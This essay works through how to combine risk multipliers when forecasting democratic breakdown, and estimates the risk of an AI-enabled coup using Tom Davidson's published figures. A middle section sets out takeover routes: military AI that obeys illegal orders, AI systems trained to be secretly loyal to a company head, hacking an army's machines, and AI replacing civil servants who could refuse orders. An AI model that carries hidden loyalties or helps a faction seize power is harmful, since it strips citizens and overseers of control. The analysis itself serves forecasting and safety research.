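Suppose that the yearly risk of breakdown is 4% in slumps and 1% in other years, and that emergencies have no effect at all. Out of 1,000 country-years, 200 are slump years. Governments declare emergencies in 100 of the slump years and in 100 of the other 800. The average risk is then 2.5% in years with an emergency and 1.4% in years without one, so emergencies appear to multiply the risk by 1.82. An analyst who multiplies the 1% baseline by both 4 and 1.82 would estimate a risk of 7.3% for a slump year with an emergency, although the true risk is 4%.

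Controlling for slumps would remove this error, but some double counting would remain if both shocks work the same way, for instance by making the public more willing to accept a strongman. The table shows three ways to combine the multipliers for emergencies and for years without growth in a democracy with a 1% baseline.

| Method | Combined multiplier | Three-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the larger multiplier | 2.3 | 6.7% |
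| Add the two increases | 3.05 | 8.9% |
| Multiply | 4.0 | 11.6% |

Using only the larger multiplier makes sense if the two shocks are really the same problem. Adding the increases makes sense if each shock creates a separate danger, and it is a reasonable default. Multiplying the two multipliers assumes that an emergency raises the risk by the same proportion in a slump as in a boom.

Some multipliers cannot be combined because they measure different outcomes. The ninefold figure for lost wars concerns the punishment of leaders, and the 1.8 figure for civil wars concerns coup attempts, so neither should be multiplied by the 1.75 for democratic decline.

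The baseline and the multiplier can also overlap. A forecaster who raises the American baseline because power has become concentrated in the presidency should use a smaller multiplier for emergencies.

Overlap between risk factors can also make their combined effect larger than the product of their separate effects. Davidson and his co-authors argue that the dangers specific to AI reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to the most capable AI advisers could ask them how to get AI weapons loyal to him into the army, and whether those weapons were loyal enough to support a coup.

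### Davidson's own estimate

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He put the risk at around 2% on existing political trends without AI. Asked about the next five years, he saw some risk but gave no figure.

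Spread evenly over 30 years, a 2% risk is 0.07% a year and a 10% risk is 0.35% a year, about five times as high. At the higher rate, the risk over three years would be 1.1%, which is within the range for a stable democracy.

But his argument implies that the danger would be greatest during the transition. If the risk stayed at its ordinary level for 27 of the 30 years and the other three accounted for the rest, those three years would have a combined risk of 8.3%. Their annual risk would be more than 40 times the ordinary rate, a multiplier far above any from earlier shocks. His 10% estimate also allows for the possibility that no fast transition happens by then. If the chance of one were 50%, the 30-year risk given a fast transition would be about 18%.

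Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in April 2025 that any specific percentage would be made up, but that he was not confident enough to put the risk below 1%. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gave 10% again and called it "very made up". He explained it as roughly two unlikely steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%. He wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either an AI company or the president. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give 19%.

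The gap between 8.3% and 1.5%, the top of the historical range for a stable democracy, therefore rests on arguments about AI, not on past cases. A multiplier doesn't suit that part of the estimate because it scales up an existing risk, and a new way of seizing power has no earlier risk to scale up.

A forecaster can add the risk of a coup without human supporters separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI makes such a coup possible within the three years, and a 10% chance that somebody would then carry one out. That adds 2 percentage points, which raises the stable democracy's risk from 0.6% (with a multiplier of two) to 2.6%.

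### What protects rich old democracies

Past breakdowns provide very little evidence about the democracies most likely to develop advanced AI first. Przeworski and Limongi's multiplier for years without growth, for example, comes entirely from poorer countries, because no rich democracy in their data broke down.

The rich democracies' combined record of 736 years without a breakdown can still put an upper limit on the baseline risk. The chance of such a record would be less than 0.1% if the true risk were 1% a year, 5% if it were 0.4%, and 48% if it were 0.1%. A baseline of 0.1% fits these countries much better than 1%, although Hungary and Turkey show that democracies above the old income threshold can now fail.

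Whether a transition would multiply that small risk depends on why these countries have been safe. If they have been safe because most voters are prosperous, an AI boom that cut most people's incomes would weaken that protection. If they have been safe because soldiers would refuse to take part in a coup, replacing soldiers with machines could remove the protection. Long-established courts and parties would still exist at first, but they would have to react to events much faster than usual. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less safe from elected leaders who remove the limits on their power, as in Hungary and Venezuela.

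Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people who grow up in such countries may be unwilling to stage a coup. Davidson partly agreed, but replied that people may not consider it because it could not succeed. The lack of attempts would then be weak evidence of what they would do if AI gave them a real chance. Davidson expects the most plausible plotter to be somebody who already has power, keeps looking for a little more, and realises only late that taking over the country is possible.

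### Would a coup still need supporters?

Anyone who applies a multiplier from past coups assumes that plotters still need other people's cooperation. Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why plotters have needed it. Soldiers do not want to fight one another or end up on the losing side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and count on nobody daring to contradict them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the other soldiers do not know that most of their comrades are also opposed. Afterwards the new rulers still need the rest of society to cooperate. In Ghana, military rulers handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction with how they were governing.

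Advanced AI could remove both constraints. Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways for a small group to gain control of an automated army:

- The army buys weapons that obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal, because nobody settled in advance whether his orders or the law came first.
- The head of an AI company replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He has them train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this on until the army buys weapons that such systems designed.
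- Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some of the army's machines and disables others.
- A company or an official uses AI and robots to build a private force quickly and in secret.

A plotter could succeed with only a tenth of the machines if the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a small faction can in Singh's account. In South Korea in 2024, the hesitation of some soldiers helped the National Assembly end martial law, but machines that obeyed the president would not have hesitated.

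All this seems unlikely to happen within three years. Armies are cautious about automation, and they already protect their systems against foreign spies. Davidson acknowledges that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment, and that secretly controlling them all could be too hard. Governments could also buy from competing suppliers, so that one company's system controls a robot and another's can shut it down.

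Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen, mainly because power is still widely spread. Almost everyone who has some power, including most employees of the AI companies, has a reason to stop a tiny group from taking all of it.

In the fast scenario he described in July 2025, robot soldiers also appear near the end. AI takes over AI research after three years, a few people control systems far more capable than any human after four, and a seizure of power follows a year later. Well before that, an elected leader could replace civil servants, who can refuse or leak orders, with AI systems that cannot. He could also use cheap AI labour to enforce existing laws selectively against his opponents. The early danger is therefore closer to executive aggrandizement than to a coup, which is another reason to rank emergency powers first.

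### Signs that the shock has begun

A multiplier for an AI transition should apply only once the transition has started, so a forecaster needs signs that distinguish it from an ordinary boom or slump.

Drago and Laine propose state revenue as one test. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. They expect the balance of revenue in other states to move towards that of these three countries as AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax.

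The average OECD government was a long way from that point. With other revenue unchanged, corporate taxes would have to rise 3.3-fold to reach 30% of revenue. If all other revenue halved, corporate taxes would only have to double, which would bring their share to 34%. The second case is more worrying because the state would be losing the income it used to get from its people.

Rising unemployment alone is not enough to distinguish an AI transition from a recession. In a recession, output and employment fall together, whereas in an AI transition output should rise while workers' share of income falls and displaced people take longer to find new work. Layoffs that a company blames on AI are not enough either, because managers may prefer that explanation to admitting that sales are falling.

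Davidson told the Future of Life Institute which political signs he would watch:

- How far the leading company's systems are ahead of its rivals' and of freely available ones.
- Whether companies share their most powerful systems with the public, or at least with several independent bodies.
- How rich and powerful individual AI companies become.
- How much of the government and army runs on AI, and whether those systems would refuse illegal orders.
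- Whether courts and legislators can see how companies and the executive use the most dangerous systems.
- The usual measures of free elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance.

He added that some of the usual measures had recently worsened in the United States. That is a reason to raise the American baseline, but weak evidence that an AI shock has begun, because elected leaders weakened democracies in the same way long before AI. Manipulated elections are also ambiguous evidence. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after reports of an online influence campaign, but it is unclear how much AI contributed.

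A forecaster could begin with a multiplier of one and change it as these signs appear. A multiplier of two would be reasonable once a government has declared an emergency and is replacing officials with AI systems that answer to its leader. A multiplier of five would require a defeat or crisis comparable to a lost war. If the army starts to deploy weapons that need no human soldiers and one person can command enough of them to take the capital, the forecaster should stop relying on past multipliers and estimate the new risk directly.
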